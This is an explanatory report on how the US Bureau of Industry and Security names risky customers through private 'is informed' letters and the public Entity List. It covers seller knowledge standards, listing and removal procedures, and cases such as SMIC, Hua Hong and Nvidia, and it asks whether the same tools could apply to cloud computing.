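# "Is informed" letters and the Entity List: how the US government names risky customers, and whether it could do so for cloud computing

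## Who decides that a customer is too risky to supply?

The US government uses "is informed" letters and the Entity List to tell companies that they need permission to supply a particular customer. Both are tools of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). BIS sends the letters privately to companies it selects, while the Entity List is public and binds anyone who deals in the items it covers. Both tools were developed around physical goods, but the value of computing power for artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether the government could name risky customers of cloud companies in the same way.

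### What a license is, and when a seller needs one

BIS acts through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover shipments out of the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, some transfers inside a foreign country, and certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology or equipment. BIS defines a license as its authorization for an export, a reexport or another regulated activity. The seller applies for a license before shipping, and BIS may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. For some customers, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which makes the license requirement close to a ban because BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve.

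Under BIS's *Part 736*, which sets out the ten general prohibitions of the EAR, a person may sell an item without a license unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends mainly on four facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will end up using it, and what they will use it for. These facts can matter separately or together. A machine tool may need a license for one country but not for its neighbor. An ordinary office computer can go almost anywhere without a license, but it needs one if the seller knows that it is meant for a missile program. Conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons program can also trigger the license requirement.

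A seller can look up the first two facts. BIS publishes a control list that gives each sensitive item a classification number, and a chart that shows which reasons for control apply to each country. The end user and the end use are harder to find out, because they are facts about somebody else's business and the customer may have reason to hide them.

### The default: the seller judges

If BIS has not given notice about a customer, the seller must judge the customer's risk itself. One prohibition bars "knowingly" exporting to forbidden end users or for forbidden end uses. Another bars proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS defines "knowledge" to include certainty or near-certainty, and also "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. It infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts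 or willfully avoids learning the facts.

That second part has been in the EAR since 1996. A commentary on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog says it is aimed at willful blindness, and that the same standard has been in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988, where it applies to companies that pay bribes through agents.

BIS's "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, explains how a seller should act under this standard. It centers on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that the goods may be bound for an improper user, use or place. If the seller sees no red flag, it may take the customer at its word and has no general duty to "go behind" what it is told. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire and then look again at everything it has learned. If doubt remains, it must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license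 application, and wait for a response.

A company may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. BIS can also impute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm.

The guidance lists more than two dozen red flags. Some use everyday examples, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others apply directly to expensive computing equipment, such as when the customer has little or no business background or the seller cannot tell who will ultimately own the goods. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added warning signs for AI chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives two examples, a buyer that supplies no final delivery or installation address and a data center that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure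 to run the chips.

It makes sense to leave this work to sellers, because they take the orders and know what a normal order looks like, and no agency could study every foreign customer of every US company. But sellers also want the sale. They have no access to intelligence reports and usually can't see what the same customer has tried to buy from their competitors, so two honest companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer.

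### The alternative: the government names the party

BIS can decide for the seller that a customer is too risky by naming that customer. A *government-side judgment* is a public agency's decision that a particular customer is too risky to supply freely. A *provider-side judgment* is the same decision made by a seller or cloud company from its own checks. Once the government has made the judgment, at least in principle the provider only has to match a name.

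BIS names customers under a different standard from the one used to hold a seller responsible. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the agency needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A significant risk looks like a lower bar than awareness of a high probability, which is the knowledge standard for sellers, so BIS may name customers whom a careful seller with the same facts could lawfully have supplied. Naming therefore gives sellers information they lack and also lets the government act earlier and on thinner evidence than the knowledge standard would require of sellers. BIS may not use this section to put US persons on the Entity List.

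### One sale, three times

Suppose that in September 2026 a US maker of AI servers receives an order for 400 of them from a Singapore company that it has never heard of. By then, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had confirmed that the agency was enforcing the license requirement for buyers headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargo, which include China. The requirement also applied to buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. The maker could therefore supply a Singapore-owned company without a license, but not a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license for such a sale unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the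 United States.

Suppose also that the buyer's sole shareholder, a Singaporean, holds the shares for a Chinese company on the Entity List, and that US officials have good evidence of this.

If BIS has sent no notice, the seller decides whether the customer is too risky. The buyer is a new company with no trading history and no installation address. These are red flags, so the seller must inquire. The buyer responds with a share register showing a Singaporean owner and a lease on space in a local data center. The government knows the buyer is risky, but the seller doesn't have that information, so it may find these documents convincing.

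Liability at this stage depends on how the seller behaved. If it ships without resolving its doubts, BIS may treat it as having had knowledge. If it inquired honestly and the buyer deceived it, its position is far stronger. It may still face some risk, because BIS's May 2026 guidance ties the license requirement to where the buyer or its parent has its headquarters and doesn't mention what the seller knew.

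**With a private "is informed" letter**, BIS makes the decision instead of the seller. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the Singapore buyer is a front for a listed company, it may tell the exporter to get a license before sending that buyer the servers. The exporter then needs the license even if it still thinks the buyer is honest. The law firm WilmerHale, writing about BIS guidance of July 2024, points out that ignoring such a letter is treated like breaching any other license requirement and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. The firm adds that a company holding a letter would find it hard to deny knowledge afterwards.

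But the letter binds only the company that receives it. A rival server maker may not know about the risk BIS has identified, and would still have to judge the customer from a share register and a lease, as the first seller did. It may take the order the following week and, if its inquiries are honest, reasonably believe that it has done nothing wrong. The buyer may not know why its first supplier withdrew either, because the provision on letters provides for notice to exporters but does not mention notice to the party concerned.

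**After a public listing**, the government again makes the judgment, this time normally through a committee of several departments. Everyone can read the name, including the buyer. BIS requires a license for the items specified in an entry whenever the listed entity is a party to the transaction, and the paragraph that sets this requirement does not mention knowledge. The general prohibition behind it does use the word "knowingly", but a seller can hardly claim not to know a name that the government has published. Any company that ships the servers without a license now risks penalties, including a rival seller that could previously have claimed ignorance.

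### What naming leaves for the seller to do

Matching a customer's name against the list is nearly mechanical when the customer is honest and has a fixed address. But the listed buyer in Singapore can register another company under a name that is on no list, and whoever sells to that company must go back to looking for red flags. BIS guidance treats it as a red flag when a new customer shares senior managers with a listed entity or asks for a product that the supplier had designed for one, neither of which a name search would reveal.

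Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Cadence Design Systems, a US company that sells chip-design software and hardware, supplied a customer named Central South CAD Center. BIS called the customer an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, and held that Cadence had "reason to know" of the link. Cadence's lawyers eventually identified the link and worked to end the relationship, but exports to another associated entity followed. In July 2025 the company admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case; penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. Although the government had named the university, the outcome still depended on whether a seller would recognize it under another name.

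Naming the customer also doesn't settle whether the *item* falls under US rules. After one of its customers was added to the Entity List, Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff applied the wrong legal test and concluded that the machines were now foreign-made. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which Miller & Chevalier report was twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows. The German company Bosch knew that its sensors and software were going to Huawei, the Chinese technology group, or its affiliates. But it overlooked a rule that brought those German products under the EAR because of the US technology behind them, and BIS fined it about $36 million. The customer's identity was not in doubt in either case. Publishing a customer's name removes an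 important source of error, but the seller can still make other mistakes.

### Five tests

The Singapore sale suggests questions to ask about any system for stopping risky customers, whether it relies on letters, a public list or sellers' own checks.

*Coverage* is the share of risky customers that the arrangement reaches and the share of possible suppliers that it binds. The private letter did badly on supplier coverage, because a rival it didn't bind could take the order. *Speed* is the time between when the government learns of a risk and when sellers have to act on it. For example, a listing in December can't stop a shipment of servers that left in September.

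*Accuracy* suffers when the government names a harmless company or fails to name a dangerous one. With a lower standard of proof, it will tend to miss fewer dangerous companies but name more harmless ones. *Resistance to evasion* is how hard it is for a named party to get the goods through a new company, a front or another country. Publishing a name alerts every seller, but it also alerts the target, which can then change its name.

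The last test is *fairness to the party named*, which means that it learns of the decision and the reasons, and can get a mistake corrected. A listed company can ask in writing to be removed, which requires knowing about the listing. A company named only in a letter to its supplier may have nothing to respond to. Fairness matters more because a company can meet the standard for listing through no fault of its own. BIS gives the example of a host government that persistently prevents US officials from checking how the goods are being used.

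### Renting in place of shipping

A cloud provider sells time on computers that stay in its own data center; the customer sends in data and instructions over the internet and gets results back. Because the customer receives no chip or server, BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice in discussing the November 2026 change of rules. A cloud provider can close an account on the day it learns something new about the customer, whereas a seller of servers loses control of them at delivery.

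## How does a company get onto the Entity List, and off it?

The Entity List is an appendix to the EAR (Supplement No. 4 to Part 744), so BIS adds a company by amending its own regulations. It does this by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A committee of several departments votes on the names first, but exporters have no new duty until BIS issues the rule.

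### From weapons programs to foreign policy in general

BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, published the first Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organizations that might divert US goods to missile programs or to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs. In August 2008, BIS expanded the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (BIS 2008). The same rule gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal.

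BIS's § 744.11 now gives five examples of such activities:

- supporting people engaged in terrorism;
- strengthening the military of a government that the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism;
- making, supplying or financing conventional weapons in a way that harms US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify who has the goods and what they are doing with them;
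- other conduct that creates a risk of EAR violations, if the committee believes that reviewing exports in advance would help prevent them.

BIS calls these examples illustrative, so the government can list a company for other reasons. BIS also counts protecting human rights as a US foreign policy interest. Several of these grounds can apply to a company that has never received US goods.

The Entity List had grown to more than 3,400 entities by September 2025, according to Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks. BIS has published few changes since then. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 entities and three addresses in October 2025. BIS removed one entity in November 2025, and added the cloud company Megaspeed and six linked companies in November 2026.

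Totals depend on what people count. In November 2024, for example, BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added 40 entities under 42 entries. BIS sorts the list by country, so a company with addresses in two countries can have two entries. The rule also added four addresses with no company name.

### Proposal and vote

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, its members represent the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. Any member department may propose a name to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must then vote within 30 days, unless all members agree to postpone.

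Nobody outside these departments has a right to propose a name, but outsiders can press the government to add one. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that commenters on earlier chip rules had asked the government to publicly identify the Chinese plants that make advanced chips, which those rules had left sellers to work out for themselves. BIS agreed that naming the plants would help exporters comply, and it listed a large group of Chinese chip companies the day it issued this rule.

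The committee needs only the "reasonable cause" described earlier, based on "specific and articulable facts". US courts also require "specific and articulable facts" for a police officer to stop someone briefly in the street, which is a lower standard than for an arrest.

A majority of the four departments can add a company to the list. If the vote is tied, for example because Defense and Energy are in favor and Commerce and State object, the case goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where more senior officials from the departments sit. A department that loses a vote can also take the case there. The next level is the Export Administration Review Board, whose members are cabinet secretaries, and after that the President. Departments settle disputes over individual license applications through the same bodies and under the same deadlines.

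The committee must be unanimous to remove a name or modify an existing entry. This makes it hard for a company to get off the list, but it can also make it harder to tighten or update an entry. For example, BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain US electronics for Iranian weapons, then modified the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company changed its name (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). On a plain reading of Supplement No. 5, each update needed every department's agreement, although adding a new company takes only a majority. The committee could presumably avoid the need for unanimity by listing the new name as a separate entity.

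### From decision to publication

A final decision counts as clearance from every member department, including any that voted against it, so the amendment skips the interagency review that other changes to the EAR go through. The committee's chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the amendment. If the committee prefers to have a party informed individually, the chair prepares an "is informed" letter instead.

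Supplement No. 5 sets a deadline for the vote but none for publication. The Commerce Department has one vote on the committee, but it controls when a listing takes effect because BIS is part of the department. A company can therefore stay off the public list after the committee has voted to add it. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the US has held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, among others.

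Once BIS acts, the change can take effect immediately. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they come into force. One large rule took effect on December 2, 2024, when BIS filed it for public inspection, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS did the same with Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Advance notice would give a company time to stock up, but without it, a company may first learn of the case against it on the same day as its suppliers. The procedure also includes no hearing before the vote.

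### One entry, field by field

That December 2024 rule, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 entities, nearly all of them in China. One was SwaySure Technology, a semiconductor company in Shenzhen. The committee gave the same single reason for adding SwaySure and nine other companies, which was that they posed a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home. BIS did not publish the facts behind this judgment. It covered more than a hundred other companies in a single sentence, which said that they aid the development or production of chips for military use.

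SwaySure's entry looks like this when shortened and put into plain words:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Country | China |
| Name | SwaySure Technology Co., Ltd. |
| Aliases | SwaySure; Shenzhen ShengWeixu Technology Company; Sheng Weixu; SWX |
| Addresses | Three in Shenzhen |
| License requirement | All items subject to the EAR, with Footnote 5 |
| License review policy | Presumption of denial for certain chip-making equipment; case by case for other items |
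| Federal Register citation | Volume 89, December 5, 2024 |

The aliases help sellers whose software checks customers' names against the list. The company's Chinese name can be spelled several ways in English, and a search for "SwaySure" alone would miss an order from "Sheng Weixu".

The addresses also help sellers. One of SwaySure's three addresses, on floors 54 to 56 of a Shenzhen office building, also appears in the entry for Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology, which BIS listed the same day. A seller who received an order from an unfamiliar company on those floors would have good reason to ask questions. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, for instance when several listed companies use it or when BIS doesn't know the name of the company there. Exporters then need a license for anyone who uses that address.

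The license requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR", including goods that could otherwise go to China without a license, such as an ordinary office computer. It applies whether SwaySure is the purchaser, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user. Exporters also lose nearly all license exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR to ship certain goods without applying for a license. The committee can still allow one, as it did in the same rule by making the chipmaker Wuhan Xinxin eligible for a new exception covering some chip-making equipment.

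The review policy sets out how BIS will treat an exporter's license application. For SwaySure, BIS presumes denial only for equipment under certain classification numbers, mostly advanced tools for making and inspecting chips, and reviews all other applications case by case. Si'En Qingdao, listed in the same rule and for the same reason, faces a presumption of denial for all items. In its November 2024 rule, BIS set a stricter policy of denial for companies that it linked to the Russian military, with case-by-case review only for food and medicine.

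The citation identifies the rule that created the entry. When BIS changes an entry, it adds another citation, so a reader can trace its history. The entry for the Hong Kong arm of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, already had three citations from 2020 and 2021 when BIS tightened it in December 2024.

The grace period for goods in transit is in the rule, not the entry. Under this "savings clause", goods that were already aboard a carrier to a port on December 2, 2024, to fill an actual order, could still be exported under the old terms if the export was completed by January 2, 2025. For the requirements linked to Footnote 5, the corresponding dates were January 2 and January 31. Goods still in the seller's warehouse did not qualify, even if the customer had paid for them.

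### The footnotes and goods made abroad

Many foreign-made goods are not subject to the EAR, so an entry covering "all items subject to the EAR" does not reach them. The footnotes change this for particular companies. Each one activates a version of the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under US control because they were made with US technology, software or equipment.

Footnote 4 matters most for computing power. BIS introduced it in October 2022, when it expanded an existing foreign direct product rule for parties on the Entity List. Suppose a Taiwanese company designs a networking chip, makes it in Taiwan and sells it to a Chinese AI company on the Entity List. If no other rule covers the chip, an ordinary listing does not affect the sale, because the chip is foreign-made and not subject to the EAR.

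If the buyer's entry has Footnote 4, the seller must check how the chip was made and who is involved in the deal. A chip meets the production test if it is a direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip plants generally rely on US equipment or technology, so their chips will often meet the test.

Under Footnote 5, the other test is whether the seller knows that a company with the footnote is a party to the transaction, or that the goods will go into something that such a company makes, buys or orders. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* describes this test and treats the other Entity List versions as similar. If the chip meets both tests, it becomes subject to the EAR, and the Taiwanese company needs a US license to sell its own product to a customer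 in China.

The other footnotes work the same way but cover different goods and customers. Footnote 1 applies to Huawei and its affiliates, and it brought Bosch's German-made sensors under US rules. Footnote 3 covers Russian and Belarusian military end users and the companies that buy for them. Footnote 5, added in December 2024, covers foreign-made chip-making equipment. BIS applied it to nine of the 140 new entities and seven already on the list.

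BIS left Footnote 4 off the Megaspeed entries in November 2026, which set off an argument over how much the footnote adds. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued the listing would do essentially nothing to stop Megaspeed from obtaining Nvidia's AI processors, because a Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them.

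McGuire's objection seems overstated for the most advanced chips. As Tom's Hardware points out, a separate foreign direct product rule already makes them subject to the EAR wherever they come from. A listing that covers all items subject to the EAR therefore covers these chips and adds a presumption of denial. The objection is more convincing for less powerful AI chips, networking chips and other data center hardware made abroad. Some of these may not be subject to the EAR, and Megaspeed may still be able to buy them.

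### What a listing leaves alone

The Entity List is a licensing tool. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), "exporters can always apply for a license", even where the policy is a presumption of denial. BIS expected its December 2024 changes to add about 200 license applications a year.

BIS describes the Entity List as a way to impose license requirements on items subject to the EAR. A listing does not freeze a company's money or forbid all business with it. Unless another law prohibits it, a listed company can keep a US bank account, sell its products to American customers and buy services that the EAR does not control. A listing also does not automatically extend to the company's unnamed subsidiaries while BIS's Affiliates Rule remains suspended. By contrast, the Treasury Department freezes the US property of people and companies on its List of Specially Designated Nationals and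 Blocked Persons, and Americans generally may not deal with them at all.

BIS keeps two other lists that people often confuse with the Entity List. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. Exporters cannot use license exceptions when dealing with these parties and must get a signed statement from the customer about the goods. The Military End-User List names companies that the government has found to be military end users in certain countries, including China. Exporters dealing with these companies need a license only for a specified set of items.

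### Getting off the list

A listed company can write to the committee's chair to ask for its entry to be removed or modified, giving reasons and supporting information. The chair must send the request to all the member departments, which have 30 days to vote, as they do on a proposal to add a name.

Under § 744.11, BIS can justify removing a company if it has stopped the activities that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume them, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. Either can be hard to show, especially for a company such as SwaySure, which the committee listed for what it might do. Such a company has no particular activity to stop and can't see the evidence that worried the government.

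The voting rule also makes removal difficult. Four departments vote, and it takes three votes to add a company but all four to remove it. A department that favors removal can escalate the case to bodies above the committee, where the decision need not be unanimous. A company whose request fails has no right to escalate it and cannot use the EAR's own appeals process. BIS must tell the company the outcome and that it is final, but Supplement No. 5 does not require BIS to explain the decision. To contest it further, the company has to go to court.

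A company can also come off the list without asking. The committee reviews the list regularly, once a year according to BIS. The committee is supposed to check whether the grounds for each listing still apply and whether names and addresses are right, and to decide whether to add or remove affiliates.

BIS announces removals the same way it announces additions, in a published rule. In November 2025, BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) deleted one Chinese entity and six aliases from another company's entry. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 13-Nov-2025* (2025) identifies them as Arrow China Electronics Trading and names listed under Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*, BIS had received promises of better export compliance and information about how the aliases related to the Hong Kong company. BIS concluded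 that the parties no longer posed a significant risk and lifted the license requirement.

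## What is an "is informed" letter, and what have such letters done?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a license, often for a sale that didn't require one the day before. The name comes from BIS's description of the recipient as a company that "is informed" of a license requirement. BIS can send such a letter without amending its regulations.

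### Who can send one, and on what grounds

BIS draws this power from several sections of Part 744 of the EAR, which deals with dangerous end uses and end users. By 2008 the power covered nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and that November BIS (2008) removed small differences in wording between the sections. Three of the current sections matter most for chips and computing.

Section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, concerns armed forces and the companies that supply them. Under it, BIS may inform a company that it needs a license for specific exports because there is an "unacceptable risk" of military use. The risk must involve China, Russia or one of five other countries, or a military end user from one of them.

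Section 744.23 applies the same test to supercomputers, advanced chips and chip-making equipment. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lets the agency require a license for shipments to "a certain end-user", so it can act on a judgment about one customer.

Section 744.6 controls what US persons do, even when the goods are not subject to the EAR, as when an American company services a machine that someone else made abroad. The threshold looks lower here, since BIS may act if an activity "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in certain countries, according to the official online text, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*.

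BIS has a lot of discretion because it does not define "unacceptable risk" in these sections. It also does not have to point to "specific and articulable facts", as it does when it adds a company to the Entity List. Even a small chance of diversion could be unacceptable if the goods were dangerous enough.

Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, a senior BIS official, can give or order an individual notice. The notice can be oral, so BIS could stop a shipment with a phone call, but a written notice must follow within two working days. These sections do not require a vote by other departments, although the End-User Review Committee can also choose a letter instead of a listing.

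BIS can publish an "is informed" notice in the Federal Register instead of sending it privately, and it has done so for whole groups of companies. The Military End-User List is legally a set of public notices under § 744.21, and the End-User Review Committee chooses the names. In § 744.6, BIS informs all US persons that certain support for advanced chip plants in China needs a license. BIS can now send similar notices to importers and manufacturers under its rules on connected vehicles, as the eCFR's *"Is-informed" notices* sets out.

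Each of the three sections also contains a general prohibition, and BIS states that the absence of a notice does not excuse anyone from complying with it. A supplier that knows its customer is a Chinese military end user, for example, needs a license for the items covered by § 744.21 whether or not BIS has written to it.

### Three milder warnings

BIS often warns a company about a customer without imposing a license requirement. Its July 2024 guidance (BIS, 2024) describes four kinds of notice that it sends to companies and universities about parties not on its public lists. The "is informed" letter is the strictest.

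The mildest is a **"supplier list" letter**, which names foreign parties that may be passing goods on to places or users of concern. BIS can send one to a company that has never dealt with any of them. In March 2024 it began sending companies the names of foreign suppliers that, according to commercial trade data, were diverting to Russia goods it wanted for its weapons programs. The recipient must check any transaction with a named party for red flags and resolve those it finds, but it does not have to refuse an order just because the party is on the list.

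In a **Project Guardian request**, BIS asks a company to look out for a specific party, or for inquiries about a specific item. It asks the company to refuse or at least suspend any such order, and to contact the nearest export enforcement office. If a company volunteers information in response, BIS will count that in the company's favor in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one.

BIS sends a company a **"red flag" letter** when one of the company's existing customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company sold it before. The company must then find positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and it should keep records of what it learned and how it reached its decision. If it can't resolve the doubt, it must drop the sale or apply for a license. If a company goes ahead anyway after a red flag letter or a Project Guardian request, BIS can use that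 against it as an aggravating factor.

BIS describes both warnings as giving the recipient knowledge of a "high probability" that a violation may occur. That is very close to the EAR's definition of knowledge, so a recipient would struggle to argue later that it had been unaware of the risk. But the recipient still decides whether to supply the customer, and may do so if it can explain the red flag.

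With an **"is informed" letter**, BIS makes the judgment itself. The letter specifies which items or activities need a license, how to apply, and how BIS will review applications. Shipping without that license violates the EAR, even if the recipient has excellent evidence that the customer is harmless. The recipient can only present that evidence in a license application.

BIS does not have to issue the milder warnings first. In the SMIC case, it went from telling suppliers that they needed no license to telling them that they did.

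### The letters that became public

BIS does not publish its individual letters, so the known cases come from leaks, press reports and companies' filings for investors. Letters that stayed secret may well differ from the known ones, for example because they concern smaller suppliers or obscure customers.

| Date | Recipients | What needed a license | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
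| September 2020 | Certain suppliers of SMIC | Some equipment, accessories and materials for SMIC | A customer | Entity List, December 2020 |
| August 2022 | Nvidia and AMD | Top AI chips for China | A product and a country | General rule, October 2022 |
| 2022 | Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA | Equipment for advanced chip plants in China | A type of customer | General rule, October 2022 |
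| July 2023 | Nvidia | Some A100 and H100 products | Certain customers and regions | Broader general rule, October 2023 |
| November 2024 | TSMC | Advanced AI chips for Chinese customers | A product and a country | General rule, January 2025 |
| April 2025 | Nvidia | H20 and comparable chips for China | A product and a country | Some licenses from August 2025 |
| May 2025 | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens | Chip-design software for China | A product and a country | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
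| April 2026 | Reportedly Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, among others | Tools and materials for two Hua Hong plants | A customer | No listing by early December 2026 |

BIS mainly used these letters to restrict a product quickly, and often published a rule for everyone later. Most of the letters did not involve a judgment about a customer. The SMIC and Hua Hong letters are the clearest evidence of how naming a customer privately works.

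### SMIC: a customer learns from its suppliers

On September 25, 2020, BIS wrote to suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC that the company and its subsidiaries presented "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use". The suppliers now needed licenses for certain products. The quotation comes from Caixin's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker* (2020), which carried a report by Bloomberg journalists who had seen a letter.

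This reversed BIS's earlier position. Some companies had applied earlier in 2020 for military end-user licenses to sell to SMIC, and the Commerce Department had told them they didn't need one, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*. BIS published no explanation for the change.

SMIC first heard of the letter from journalists. In its *Clarification Announcement* (2020), dated September 27, the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange that media outlets had sent it a document and asked it to confirm that the document was real. SMIC had received nothing official, and it denied any relationship with the Chinese military.

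A week later, SMIC's *Further Information on U.S. Export Restrictions* (2020) described the restriction, using details the company had got by asking its suppliers. BIS had sent some of them letters under § 744.21(b) covering certain US equipment, accessories and raw materials. SMIC warned investors of longer and less certain deliveries, and said it had begun talking to BIS.

The letters were milder than a listing, which would have made any license hard to get. The listing followed 12 weeks later. Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020) describes BIS's announcement on December 18 that it was adding SMIC and 60 other entities to the Entity List. Until then, the letters bound only the suppliers that had received them.

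After receiving the letter, one of the recipients, Applied Materials, looked for a way to keep selling to SMIC. The day after the notice, a senior executive wrote that the company needed to go into "hyper drive" on its South Korean operations, according to Tom's Hardware, which quotes BIS's proposed charging letter. Applied Materials partly built machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and exported them from there to SMIC. In 2026, the company agreed to pay a $252 million penalty over its sales to SMIC.

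According to the law firm Fenwick, the place of production mattered because a machine made abroad was at the time subject to the EAR if more than 25% of it was controlled US content. A company that could genuinely make the machine in South Korea with less controlled US content than that might have supplied SMIC legally. BIS held that these machines were still subject to US rules.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* alleges 56 violations. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 13-Feb-2026* (2026) describes one from November 8, 2020, when Applied Materials tried to send ion-implanting equipment, used to alter the electrical properties of silicon, to a SMIC subsidiary. The letter was then in force, but BIS had not yet added the subsidiary to the Entity List. Other shipments went to SMIC companies after BIS had listed them, so the public listing did not stop the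 shipments either.

The penalty came more than five years after the letter. It was the second-highest the agency had ever imposed, according to BIS (2026), and it came with a suspended three-year export ban. A penalty of that size gives recipients a strong reason to obey future letters, but it did not keep the machines from SMIC.

### Hua Hong: naming two plants

In April 2026, BIS again used letters against a Chinese chipmaker, this time Hua Hong. According to Reuters, Hua Hong is China's second-largest chipmaker, and its contract chipmaking business, Huali Microelectronics, was preparing to make chips with a 7-nanometer process. At the time, only SMIC could do this in China. Huali aimed to produce a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

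The Commerce Department wrote to at least a handful of companies about tools and other materials for two Hua Hong plants that US officials believed might make China's most sophisticated chips. *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*, in The Straits Times, relies on two people familiar with the matter, who believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA had received letters. The three companies' shares fell between 3.1% and 5.8% on the day Reuters published the story.

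Under § 744.23, a supplier already needed a license to ship anything subject to the EAR to a Chinese plant that it knew was producing advanced chips. For many chip-making tools, it also needed a license if it did not know what the plant was producing. But a supplier with good reason to think a plant made only older kinds of chips could ship many tools without one. The letters presumably ended that option for these two plants, because the government's view of Hua Hong replaced each supplier's own.

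It is hard to tell how much this slowed Hua Hong. One of the sources said that US toolmakers and other suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were supplying a plant under construction or one changing its equipment to make more advanced chips. Hua Hong might be able to buy replacements from other foreign companies or Chinese ones.

BIS still used these letters to name risky customers privately during the 13 months in which it added nobody to the Entity List. When it resumed listings in November 2026, it added Megaspeed and its linked companies but not Hua Hong.

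### Letters that work like rules

On August 26, 2022, the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 AI chips to China or Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. The requirement also covered systems containing those chips and any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips.

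The stated reason was the risk of military use, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) linked the notice to § 744.21. But BIS applied the license requirement to every buyer in China, including civilian companies such as online retailers that wanted A100s. The requirement put at risk about $400 million of sales that Nvidia had already booked for the quarter, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*.

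AMD received a similar letter, and the three big US toolmakers received letters about advanced chip plants in China. On October 7, six weeks after Nvidia came under the restriction, BIS announced a general rule that applied it to everyone. The published rule (BIS 2022) controlled advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, and added a control on supercomputer uses.

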